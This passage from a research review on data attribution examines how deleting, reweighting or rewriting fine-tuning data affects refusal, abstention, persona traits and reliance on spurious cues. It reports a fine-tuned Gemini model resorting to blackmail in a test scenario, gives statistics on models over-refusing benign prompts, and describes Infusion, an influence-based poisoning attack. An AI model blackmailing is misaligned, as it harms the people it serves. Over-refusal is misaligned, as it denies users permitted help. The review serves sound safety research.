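Luo and colleagues found the same contrast when they tested refusal instead of abstention on OLMo2-7B. They ranked the examples by influence on refusing 300 harmful prompts. The table's first three score columns cover harmful prompts, including adversarial ones from WildJailbreak. XSTest is a benchmark of benign prompts that look harmful, so a lower score there suggests that the model refuses too much.

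| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench | WildGuard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.516 |
| New refusing responses | Top-ranked | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.952 | 0.252 |
| New refusing responses | Bottom-ranked | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.947 | 0.368 |
| New refusing responses | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.917 | 0.504 |
| Double weight | Top-ranked | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.536 |
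| Double weight | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.935 | 0.524 |
| Deletion | Top-ranked | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.947 | 0.472 |
| Deletion | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.921 | 0.600 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal weakened refusal less than deleting random examples did, on these three benchmarks and two others. Doubling the weight of the supposedly supportive examples lowered the scores on all five. Most of these changes are small, and deleting random examples moved the XSTest score by 0.084, so no single change is strong evidence. The XSTest score changed far more after rewriting, falling from 0.516 to 0.252.

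### Why new responses do more than deletion

These results may still be consistent with the influence formula, which predicts the effect of editing an example from the difference between the scores of its new and old versions. Luo and colleagues computed both scores for the selected abstention examples, using the model from before the rewriting. The new responses scored much higher than the old ones, and the difference was largest for the bottom-ranked examples, whose scores changed from negative to positive. Rewriting the bottom-ranked group raised recall more in three of the four models, so the first-order theory was right about the direction of the change and mostly right about which group would matter more.

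Rewriting probably has a larger effect because the rewritten responses have larger gradients. Many of the original responses have small gradients by the end of fine-tuning, but a refusal to answer a question about music has a large one because it is improbable.

Redundancy is another likely reason. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits were much weaker when the responses to the same prompts came from other model families.

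The researchers then replaced only some of Gemini's responses. When they replaced its responses to the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, the confusion about the year disappeared. Replacing its responses to 540 prompts that led to role-play removed the blackmail. Dropping the same prompts instead had almost no effect. Google DeepMind argues that attribution by removal suits behaviours that need a few particular examples, but misses behaviours that any large enough part of the data can produce.

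Replacing a training example removes one that may support the old behaviour and adds one that teaches something else, so a successful replacement doesn't show that the original example caused the behaviour. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, ranking examples by the absolute size of their influence worked about as well as using the sign. Prompts at both ends of the ranking were also unusually likely to be about something unanswerable. EK-FAC seems to have found prompts where abstention was at issue and where new training would carry over to the test questions. That is useful to a developer who wants to change a model, but it is weaker evidence about where the model's existing abstention came from.

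Looking for such prompts directly was less effective. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to recognise unanswerable questions. Rewriting the examples the probe scored highest barely increased abstention, probably because many of the responses in those examples were already abstentions.

### Seven behaviours that filtering mostly failed to remove

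In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee, with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested deletion on a wider range of behaviours. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's original fine-tuning data. They started from the mid-trained model, which had already had an extra stage of training on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning.

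They picked seven behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting an alternative. For each behaviour, they ranked the data with EK-FAC, a linear probe, a similarity measure on activations, and a language-model judge that read every example. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with random removal.

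Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering reduced clearly more than removing random examples did, and the probe and the judge worked best. For the other behaviours, removing the top-ranked 10% of examples generally did no better than removing a random 10%, and even removing 25% made little difference. The result for feelings is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

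Filtering with the probe greatly reduced references to ethical frameworks, but the training run had failed. The retrained model also scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour, so it had hardly learned to act as an assistant. A robustness test that does not check the model's general ability could be misleading in the same way.

#### A check on data with a known cause

Rosser and Lee first checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, as in Kowal and colleagues' experiments. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

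| Method | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation similarity | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the difference between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be due to chance. As in Li and colleagues' test on harmful fine-tuning data, a method based on activations did better than one based on gradients. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than activation similarity did, but left about twice as much misalignment. So unless the difference between the two runs was noise, the remaining examples must have differed in how much damage they did.

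The check shows that deletion can work when the cause is known and the method removes nearly all of it, but not that the methods can find the source of a behaviour when that source is spread thinly across ordinary data.

#### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that most of the seven behaviours were already present in the mid-trained model as part of an assistant persona. On this view, fine-tuning mainly elicits the persona, and almost any chat data can do this. Most of the behaviours still appeared when they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems. Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay" also made it behave more like the fine-tuned one.

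Refusal, by contrast, did not increase at all after training on the narrow data, or when the model's reasoning started with "Okay". It returned when the coding data also included the 25% of examples that the judge or probe ranked highest for refusal. This suggests that the selected examples were enough to teach refusal, but a random 25% of the full data might also have contained enough refusals. Rosser and Lee do not report that comparison.

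Elicitation does not fully explain which behaviours can be filtered out. Rosser and Lee cut off a fine-tuned model's answer just before a behaviour appeared and let the mid-trained model continue. They concluded that fine-tuning had taught both refusal and the validation of feelings, yet only refusal could be filtered out. Removing 10% of the data had more effect on the validation of feelings when they started from a model without mid-training, so mid-training may explain part of the difference.

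One reader of the post thought the title misleading, and a member of the team agreed that the work provides no evidence about filtering pretraining data. Another reader questioned the experiment on bold text, in which removing the bold markers from training documents had not reduced the model's use of bold. In this reader's quick replication, removing the markers from the right documents, and not only from the coding data, did reduce it. The reader also found that the starting model used bold in 69% of its answers, not 29%, so fine-tuning had a smaller effect. The reader warned that the replication might differ from the original in subtle ways, such as the questions used.

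The fine-tuned model's low quality is another limitation. A judge rated only 49% of its answers as usable assistant responses, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. But filtering also had little effect in Google DeepMind's experiments, which used a stronger model and other traits, so the difficulty is probably not specific to Rosser and Lee's shortened training.

### Why the two studies disagree about deleting refusal data

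Deleting the top-ranked examples weakened refusal for Rosser and Lee, who removed 10% or 25% of the data, but not for Luo and colleagues, who removed 2.5%. Tülu 3 contains curated safety data, and a model needs little of that. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, cite earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the fine-tuning data and the model responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. If a tenth of Luo and colleagues' 64,000 examples taught refusal, deleting 1,600 of them would leave 4,800, still nearly 8% of the remaining data, so even a perfect ranking might have had little effect.

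The selection method also matters. Luo and colleagues chose the examples to delete with EK-FAC, whereas Rosser and Lee's best results on refusal came from a probe and a judge. A judge can detect refusals directly and remove most of them. EK-FAC selects examples with a large effect at the end of training, which may include many non-refusals and miss refusals the model has learned thoroughly. EK-FAC deletion was also weak in Rosser and Lee's mixed-data check, so the studies largely agree on that method.

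Third, the experiments started from different models. Rosser and Lee's mid-trained model seems to have learned refusal almost entirely from the fine-tuning data, so removing the relevant examples could remove the behaviour. Luo and colleagues used a model that may already have learned some refusal in earlier training, which deleting fine-tuning data could not have removed. They also measured refusal early in fine-tuning, while safety scores were still rising. At that point, the model would probably not have seen many of the deleted examples even if they had been kept.

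Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) provides a third case, in which preference training weakened OLMo 2 7B's refusals. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests even when they came with an instruction about length or format. After preference training, which taught it to favour one of two responses to each prompt, it often complied when the extra instruction was present but still refused when it was absent. Xiao and Aranguri built a probe by comparing activations for the model's responses before and after preference training, and used it to rank the 378,000 preference pairs. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the other refused.

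Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, and repeating the preference training cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%, but slightly reduced mathematics performance. The probe did better than a gradient-based method or a language-model judge when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but worse when they removed the smallest number. Removing pairs worked here because the model already refused harmful requests before preference training, and it mostly kept doing so without the pairs that undid its refusal.

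These cases suggest that deletion works best when the behaviour comes mainly from the training stage being edited and the method can remove most of the relevant data, but nobody has separated the three explanations. A direct test would delete 2.5%, 10% and 25% of the same dataset, selecting examples once with EK-FAC and once with a probe, and retrain from both starting models each time.

### Robust refusal and more frequent refusal

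Refusal is robust only if the model refuses a harmful request however it is disguised and still answers benign requests that resemble it, such as how to kill a Python process. Luo and colleagues' best intervention raised the score on adversarial harmful prompts by 0.088 but lowered the score on XSTest, which includes such benign requests, by 0.264. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the model refusing more often.

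The XSTest score should be interpreted with some caution. Training in the opposite direction weakened refusal but also lowered the score, which would not happen if the score measured only how often the model answers benign prompts. On a separate set of benign prompts from WildJailbreak, the score rose from 0.644 to 0.764 after rewriting towards refusal. Luo and colleagues treat higher scores as better on every benchmark, but a score that rises along with refusal on benign prompts may be counting refusals. If so, the increase is further evidence of over-refusal.

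Lu, Xu and colleagues explain why refusals of harmful prompts and of benign prompts that resemble them tend to rise together. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three also refused more than 20% of the benign look-alikes. The gradients for the two kinds of prompt stayed very similar throughout training, so each step that made a model refuse one kind made it refuse the other too. Even for ordinary prompts, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

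This is a problem for attribution as well. If a training example has nearly the same influence on refusing harmful prompts as on refusing benign ones, a ranking based only on harmful prompts will favour examples that make the model refuse everything. Luo and colleagues' 300 refusal queries were all harmful. A better measure would subtract the log-probability of refusing benign look-alikes:

$$f(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid h_j)-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid b_j)\Big]$$

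Here $h_j$ is a harmful prompt and $b_j$ is a benign one with similar wording. Luo and colleagues suspect that their broad set of queries caused the over-refusal, but they did not try a contrast like this one. The contrast would only improve the selection, and the model would still need to learn from the new responses which prompts to refuse. Lu and colleagues address over-refusal by training the model to separate its internal representations of harmful prompts and benign look-alikes before it learns to refuse. They report less over-refusal with the same safety.

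In the abstention experiments, recall rose much more than precision fell, but accuracy, the share of questions on which the model was right to abstain or to answer, hardly changed. For OLMo2-7B, it was 0.701 before Luo and colleagues rewrote the bottom-ranked examples and 0.700 after. The model became more willing to abstain but not clearly better at judging when to do so. The published figures imply that abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 63%, while mistaken abstention on answerable ones rose from about 11% to 24%.

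The extra abstention was at least partly specific to the types of question in the queries. Recall rose most on questions with unknown answers or false premises, which made up most of the 300 queries. On questions with missing context, rewriting the selected examples often raised recall less than rewriting random ones. A case history that lacks a necessary test result is a question with missing context, so a developer who wants a clinical model to abstain in such cases would need queries that leave out essential information.

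In a small experiment in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to remove the examples that cause over-refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 refusals of harmful prompts and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones. Their method fits a simple linear model that predicts refusal from 75 features of the network's activations, then estimates how one training step on each example would change the linear model's coefficients. It can flag a refusal that mainly affects an unintended feature, such as the refusal of one sexual question that mostly made a feature for ordinary informational requests count towards refusal.

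The table shows how many of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts each version refused, worked out from the published rates.

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Without automatically flagged examples | 96 | 36 |
| Without flagged examples that people confirmed | 96 | 28 |

Removing the confirmed examples prevented about a quarter of the wrongful refusals and let through only one more harmful request. However, Habibi and colleagues did not compare this with removing an equal number of random examples. The filtered sets also differed in their balance of refusals and helpful answers, so the improvement may come partly from training on fewer refusals. The linear model is also a rough guide, since it classified only 64% to 70% of the test prompts correctly.

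Goodfire's experiment comes closer to measuring robust refusal, because it tests whether an irrelevant instruction changes the model's response to a harmful request. Filtering the preference data made the model less sensitive to the instruction without worsening its XSTest result. The improvement also held for kinds of added instruction that the researchers had not used to build the probe.

Adding more safety data is an unreliable alternative. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning on mathematics problems and found that safer models generally refused more prompts on XSTest. With one safety dataset, a few examples greatly reduced harmful responses, but a larger share sometimes increased them again, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of risk.

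Well-chosen benign examples may help more. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the cues in harmful training prompts that a model learns to associate with refusal, then generates benign prompts containing the same cues. Fine-tuning with 248 of these examples balanced safety and over-refusal better than fine-tuning with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. The examples show that a suspicious phrase does not by itself make a request harmful. An attribution measure based only on how often a model refuses harmful prompts would probably rank them as unhelpful, although they teach a distinction that robust refusal requires.

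## Experiments on resistance to misleading cues and new data sources

A harmless prompt with a suspicious phrase is a counterexample because it contains the cue but does not call for the usual answer. Classification tasks offer the most direct test of whether a few counterexamples can make a model robust, since researchers can find the counterexamples, delete them and retrain the model. In one such task, deleting about 6% of the training data reduced most pretrained models' accuracy to about chance on questions they had handled fairly well. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and use small classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels instead of writing text.

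The task is natural language inference, in which a model judges whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. In MultiNLI, a dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so a model can score well by checking for shared words. HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs, tests for this shortcut. Every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but the second follows in only half of the pairs, so a model that relies entirely on shared words scores 50%. In one pair where it does not follow, the first sentence is "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and the second is "The manager saw the tourists".

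### Deleting the counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text. One copy of BERT started from random parameters, without pretraining.

| Model | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
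|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

MultiNLI contains 727 pairs (0.2% of the data) like those in the difficult half of HANS, where the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. Tu and colleagues took all the pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first and ranked them by how many words the two sentences share. They then removed more and more of the pairs with the most shared words and fine-tuned the models again. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most of the pretrained models had close to 50% accuracy on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs left their accuracy unchanged.

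However, 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, so this result shows that robustness depended on a small minority of the data but not on a handful of examples. A second experiment found an effect from far fewer examples. The task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and the test set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. Tu and colleagues trained BERT on 364,000 question pairs from the website Quora together with several related datasets. Removing 228 Quora pairs with the same words but different meanings, 0.06% of the Quora data, lowered accuracy on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Accuracy on ordinary Quora questions stayed at 91.3% throughout. Even with the counterexamples, the model got fewer than half of the PAWS pairs right,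 so the counterexamples supported only weak robustness.

Deleting counterexamples also makes the shortcut fit the remaining data almost perfectly, because nearly all the sentence pairs with the most shared words then have the same label. The model may do worse on HANS because it has lost examples from which it learned to attend to grammar, or because the shortcut has become more reliable. A random baseline can't separate these explanations. Removing high-overlap pairs of either label would help, since the model would then have little evidence about how to label such pairs.

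### Did the counterexamples teach robustness or activate it?

Neither the counterexamples nor pretraining was enough alone. BERT without pretraining saw all the counterexamples and still scored 49.9% on HANS, and most pretrained models fell to about 50% without the counterexamples. If BERT-base scores 62.5% with both and about 50% when either is missing, the whole 12.5-point gain depends on each of them and cannot be meaningfully divided between them. A method that scores only the fine-tuning data would attribute all of the gain to the counterexamples, because it takes the pretrained model as given. The comparison is imperfect because BERT without pretraining was also much worse at the ordinary task and may have been too weak to learn from the counterexamples.

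These results don't fit well with Rosser and Lee's elicitation explanation, that almost any chat data can bring out an assistant persona. The more than 360,000 fine-tuning examples left after the deletion did not make the models robust. A narrower version is more plausible, in which pretraining teaches grammar and the counterexamples show that grammar matters for this task. If so, counterexamples to one pattern should also help with similar patterns.

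HANS provides some evidence against such broad transfer. It covers three patterns, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order, copies an unbroken stretch of it, or copies a complete grammatical unit. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the any-order kind. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on related datasets as well, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5% on the any-order pattern, but only from 52.7% to 53.1% on unbroken stretches and from 59.1% to 61.9% on grammatical units. Adding HANS to the training data for the paraphrase task raised accuracy on PAWS by just 0.6 points, although models that rely on shared words do badly on both test sets. The models seem to have learned something fairly specific to the pattern and the task.

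Models that process images as well as text show more transfer. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two such models on a varied set of spurious cues, and their accuracy improved on cues outside the set. But their accuracy on ordinary images fell, so they may partly have learned to rely less on features that are usually informative. Including ordinary images in the fine-tuning data recovered much of the lost accuracy.

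Some models can also become more robust without any new training. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each input with different values of the cue, then take a weighted average of the original model's predictions. This performs almost as well as fine-tuning on data in which the cue is uninformative, so the original model must have learned a good deal about the real signal as well as the cue. In such cases, counterexamples in training may mainly change how much weight the model gives to each.

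### Finding useful examples without knowing the cue

Unlike Tu and colleagues, who knew which shortcut to look for, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, looked for counterexamples without that knowledge. They trained a weak model that ignores word order and recorded every example that it either never classified correctly or classified correctly and later got wrong. This gave 63,390 "forgettable" examples from MultiNLI. In these examples, sentence pairs share more words on average when the second sentence does not follow from the first than when it does, which is the reverse of the full dataset.

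They then fine-tuned BERT on all of MultiNLI and again on only the forgettable examples. The second round raised accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5%, compared with 63.6% when it used the same number of random examples. It lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.4% to 83.1%. The examples that BERT itself forgot were slightly less useful, raising accuracy on HANS to 68.9%. A weak model may be better at finding counterexamples because it has little to rely on except shortcuts.

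Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used more of the information from training. They recorded the probability $p_e$ that the model assigned to an example's correct label after each of $E$ passes through the data, then computed its average (confidence) and standard deviation (variability):

$$\hat\mu=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e,\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat\mu)^2}$$

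An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 has a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of 0.30. Plotting every example by these two numbers gives a map of the dataset. Most examples are easy, with high confidence and low variability. Some are hard, with low confidence and low variability, and others are ambiguous to the model, with high variability.

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on only the most ambiguous third of each of four datasets and tested it on data from other sources. The datasets cover commonsense reasoning (WinoGrande), natural language inference (SNLI and MultiNLI) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

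| Training data | Test data | All training data | Random third | Most ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 61.8% | 60.4% | 63.5% |
| MultiNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 65.0% | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.9% |

Accuracy on the original sources fell by at most one point. The gains on new sources are modest, and the SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs, but training on the ambiguous third beat training on the full dataset every time. As with the subsets that Li and colleagues selected, this shows that the ambiguous examples were enough to produce the robustness, but it doesn't show that they are the reason a model trained on the full dataset is robust.

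Easy examples also mattered. A model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande did no better than chance. When the researchers replaced a tenth of that subset with easy examples, the model learned, and it outperformed a model trained on a random subset of the same size when both were tested on data from the original source. An example that is nearly useless in a large dataset can therefore be essential in a small one, so its value for robustness depends on what else the developer keeps.

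### Using influence to expose and weaken a cue

Unlike these methods, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* estimates a training example's effect on a chosen behaviour, using LiSSA on a BERT model fine-tuned on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs. For 30 HANS questions, the two sentences in the most influential training pairs tended to share many words, whether the pairs supported or opposed the model's answer. The researchers measured this tendency with a U-shaped curve, which was about five times as steep for HANS questions as for ordinary MultiNLI questions. It was equally steep whether or not the model predicted that the second sentence followed from the first. When the researchers added "not" to the second sentence, the curve for shared words became much flatter, and negation became more common among the influential examples.

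These patterns suggest which cues a model might use but do not show that it uses them. All HANS pairs share many words, so a method that simply favours similar examples would also rank high-overlap pairs at the top. The paper calls the pattern necessary but not sufficient evidence of reliance on a cue. *UNMASK* (2026) makes the same distinction by first looking for cues in the data and then testing which ones the classifier relies on.

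To check the scores, the researchers removed the 10% of training pairs that most supported each prediction and retrained the model. Its confidence in its predictions fell by 11.6% on average, but rose by 0.1% when pairs were removed at random. This is good evidence that the scores found influential examples, but not that those examples supported robustness, because the predictions could be right or wrong. The training sample was also too small to test the rare counterexamples, since a random 10,000 pairs from MultiNLI would contain fewer than 20 of Tu and colleagues' 727.

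Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, tried to reduce reliance on a cue without deleting anything. Their method picks a training example $p$ and compares it with two groups that have the same label, one with the same cue ($A$) and one with a different cue ($B$). If the model ignores the cue, both groups should influence $p$ equally. Training therefore alternates between the usual loss and a penalty on the difference:

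$$J=\Big(\frac1k\sum_{z\in A}s(z,p)-\frac1k\sum_{z\in B}s(z,p)\Big)^2$$

Here $k$ is the size of each group, and $s$ is the similarity between two gradients after scaling them to the same length. The score leaves out the inverse Hessian, but reducing the penalty still requires second derivatives of the loss on the compared examples.

In one test, BERT classified sentences as short or long. An added first word matched the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. The penalty raised accuracy from 76.0% to 80.5%, compared with 85.0% for a model trained on data without the cue. On a grammatical task, it raised accuracy from 75.3% to 88.2%. A simpler version that compares only the model's final internal representations of the examples did about as well, reaching 82.2% and 87.5% on the two tasks. The benefit may therefore come from making the representations of examples with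 the same label more alike, which would not require accurate estimates of influence. Both versions require knowing the cue for at least part of the training data.

### Removing examples that hurt the worst-served group

A developer can also remove the examples that encourage the shortcut. In the three-example calculation, this means deleting A, which pairs the cue with the diagnosis, whereas Tu and colleagues deleted examples like C, which contradict the cue. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use TRAK to choose which examples to remove. They divide a small validation set into groups by label and cue, then average each training example's influence on the log-odds of the right answer within each group. A positive score here marks a helpful example. Each example's overall score gives more weight to groups with a high loss:

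$$A(z)=\sum_g w_g\,\tau_g(z),\qquad w_g=\frac{e^{\ell_g}}{\sum_{g'}e^{\ell_{g'}}}$$

where $\tau_g(z)$ is the example's average influence on group $g$ and $\ell_g$ is that group's loss. With two groups whose losses are 2 and 0.5, the weights are 0.82 and 0.18. An example that scores −0.3 for the first group and +0.5 for the second gets an overall score of −0.15. Jain and colleagues remove every example with a negative score and retrain.

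Jain and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets and on MultiNLI, where the misleading cue was a negation word. Accuracy on MultiNLI's worst group rose from 67.2% to 76.0%. Discarding examples to make the groups equal in size reached only 67.8%, so it mattered which examples they removed, not just how many came from each group. A method that trains directly to improve accuracy on the worst group reached 77.7%, but it requires the cue to be labelled in every training example. In a dataset of faces, they removed about 10,000 images, while equalising the groups would have required removing 30,000.

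This is the clearest case here of attribution improving a language classifier's robustness to a known cue. But the scores take a lot of compute, because Jain and colleagues typically average them over 100 models, each trained on half the data. Many of the lowest-scoring face images were also mislabelled, so removing them could improve robustness by correcting the data instead of weakening the cue. The MultiNLI result may have a similar explanation.

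### Generative language models

Few studies have done the same with generative models. The closest work changes the fine-tuning data and measures robustness but does not estimate the influence of individual examples. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested them on other natural language inference datasets.

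| Model | SNLI | Challenging new sources | Easier new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini after | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash before | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash after | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

BERT learned the task during fine-tuning, but these models could already do it, and fine-tuning made them less robust on the challenging sources. The SNLI data therefore cannot explain their original robustness. At most, it can explain why they lost some of it and which examples would have helped preserve it.

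Stacey and colleagues also replaced up to 500 random examples per label with examples that the fine-tuned model got wrong, which resembles a search for counterexamples. Average accuracy on the challenging sources was 59.4%, compared with 59.5% for random replacements, but accuracy rose by almost 7 points on one dataset and fell by almost 5 on another. Other ways of adding more complex examples did improve accuracy on the challenging sources. An approach that helped BERT on HANS may therefore not help larger models or improve results on broader tests.

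The number of examples with a misleading cue is also a poor guide to how much harm the cue does. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples had a misleading pattern. In one version, correct answers always included an unnecessary date. Raising the share from 10% to 90% greatly reduced accuracy on some questions about documents, but accuracy on mathematics problems stayed similar or rose slightly. Preference training did better on mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document tasks.

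Most work on rewording measures robustness without tracing it to training examples. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tests five models with reworded prompts on 120 tasks and considers whether a prompt's closeness to the training data matters. Closeness only measures resemblance, so it does not show which examples made a model robust. Jiao and colleagues retrained generative models without the top-ranked examples and found that the models repeated planted false facts less often, but this tests recall of facts rather than resistance to misleading cues. Influence rankings can also reflect shortcuts. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) finds that influence scores correlate with the length of an example, even with normalised gradients.

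Work on adversarial training data is similarly limited. Luo and colleagues describe Infusion, an attack that uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples so that the model misbehaves. It reliably changed the behaviour of image models, but its effects on language models faded with longer training. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study alterations meant to make a model more robust. They trained a simple classifier, altered its training inputs to make them harder for it to classify, and trained a second classifier on the altered inputs. When the alterations were large, the second classifier relied more on a spurious cue if the cue was easier to detect than the real signal, and less if it was harder. These results come from theory and artificial data, so they are only suggestive for language models.

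### When counterexamples are easy to detect as members

A rare counterexample may be both important for robustness and easy to detect with membership inference. A model that relies on the shortcut predicts the counterexample badly unless it was in the training data, so training on it lowers its loss a lot. Feldman and Zhang found a similar link for rare types of photograph. Tu and colleagues found that BERT took more than 15 passes through MultiNLI to bring the loss on high-overlap counterexamples close to zero, longer than for the average example. They did not run membership tests, but their result suggests that a simple loss threshold could misclassify these counterexamples as non-members after only a few passes. A test with reference models might avoid this error.

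Counterexamples that teach the same thing can be important as a group but hard to detect individually. Suppose that $k$ identical counterexamples pull one parameter towards 1, and a ridge penalty as strong as one example pulls it towards 0. With squared loss, the parameter ends up at $k/(k+1)$. If there is one counterexample, deleting it moves the parameter from 0.5 to 0. If there are ten, deleting one moves the parameter only from 0.909 to 0.900, which a membership test would probably miss, but deleting all ten moves it from 0.909 to 0.

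Pretraining could have a similar effect. If it helps a model learn a general rule from a few counterexamples, those counterexamples would matter more for robustness. They would also be harder to detect with membership inference, because the model would predict new counterexamples almost as well as the ones it was trained on.

Mislabelled examples can be easy to detect with membership inference because a model must memorise them, but they often do harm. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels and found that the altered examples moved towards the low-confidence part of their dataset map. They then used confidence to flag suspicious examples in the original data. By their own judgement, 67% of the flagged examples they checked had a wrong or ambiguous label, compared with 13% of the unflagged examples they checked. A list of the training examples with the strongest membership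 signals would therefore probably mix useful counterexamples with labelling errors. An investigator would have to read the examples or retrain without them to tell them apart.

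## Observation of large models on mathematics, code, medicine and other specialist tasks

Researchers can test a hypothesis on a small classifier by deleting a few thousand examples and fine-tuning it again, but pretraining a large language model again for every hypothesis would take far too much compute. Most studies of large models therefore start from a finished model, score a sample of its training texts by their influence on chosen answers, and look for patterns among the highest-ranked texts.

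This design can help distinguish between explanations of an answer. If a model solves an algebra problem by recalling a copy of it, that copy should rank near the top, but if it applies a general method, many texts that use the method should rank highly. However, the design cannot show that the model would answer differently if it had been trained without those texts. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on refusal and abstention, deleting the top-ranked examples often did no more than deleting random ones. The studies also measure influence on the probability of a particular answer, and a text that makes a correct answer more likely may not help the model keep that answer when a misleading remark appears.

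### Anthropic's study of models with up to 52 billion parameters

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic scored pretraining texts for four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Those models are old, but later studies build on the method and the findings.

The researchers had a keyword filter that selected texts for scoring only if they shared distinctive words with the query. This made queries hard to compare, since two queries could have different top texts simply because the filter had selected different texts for them. For most of the analysis, the researchers instead scored at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens. Extrapolating from the distribution of scores, they estimated that about 5 million would usually be enough to find ten sequences as influential as the filter's best ten.

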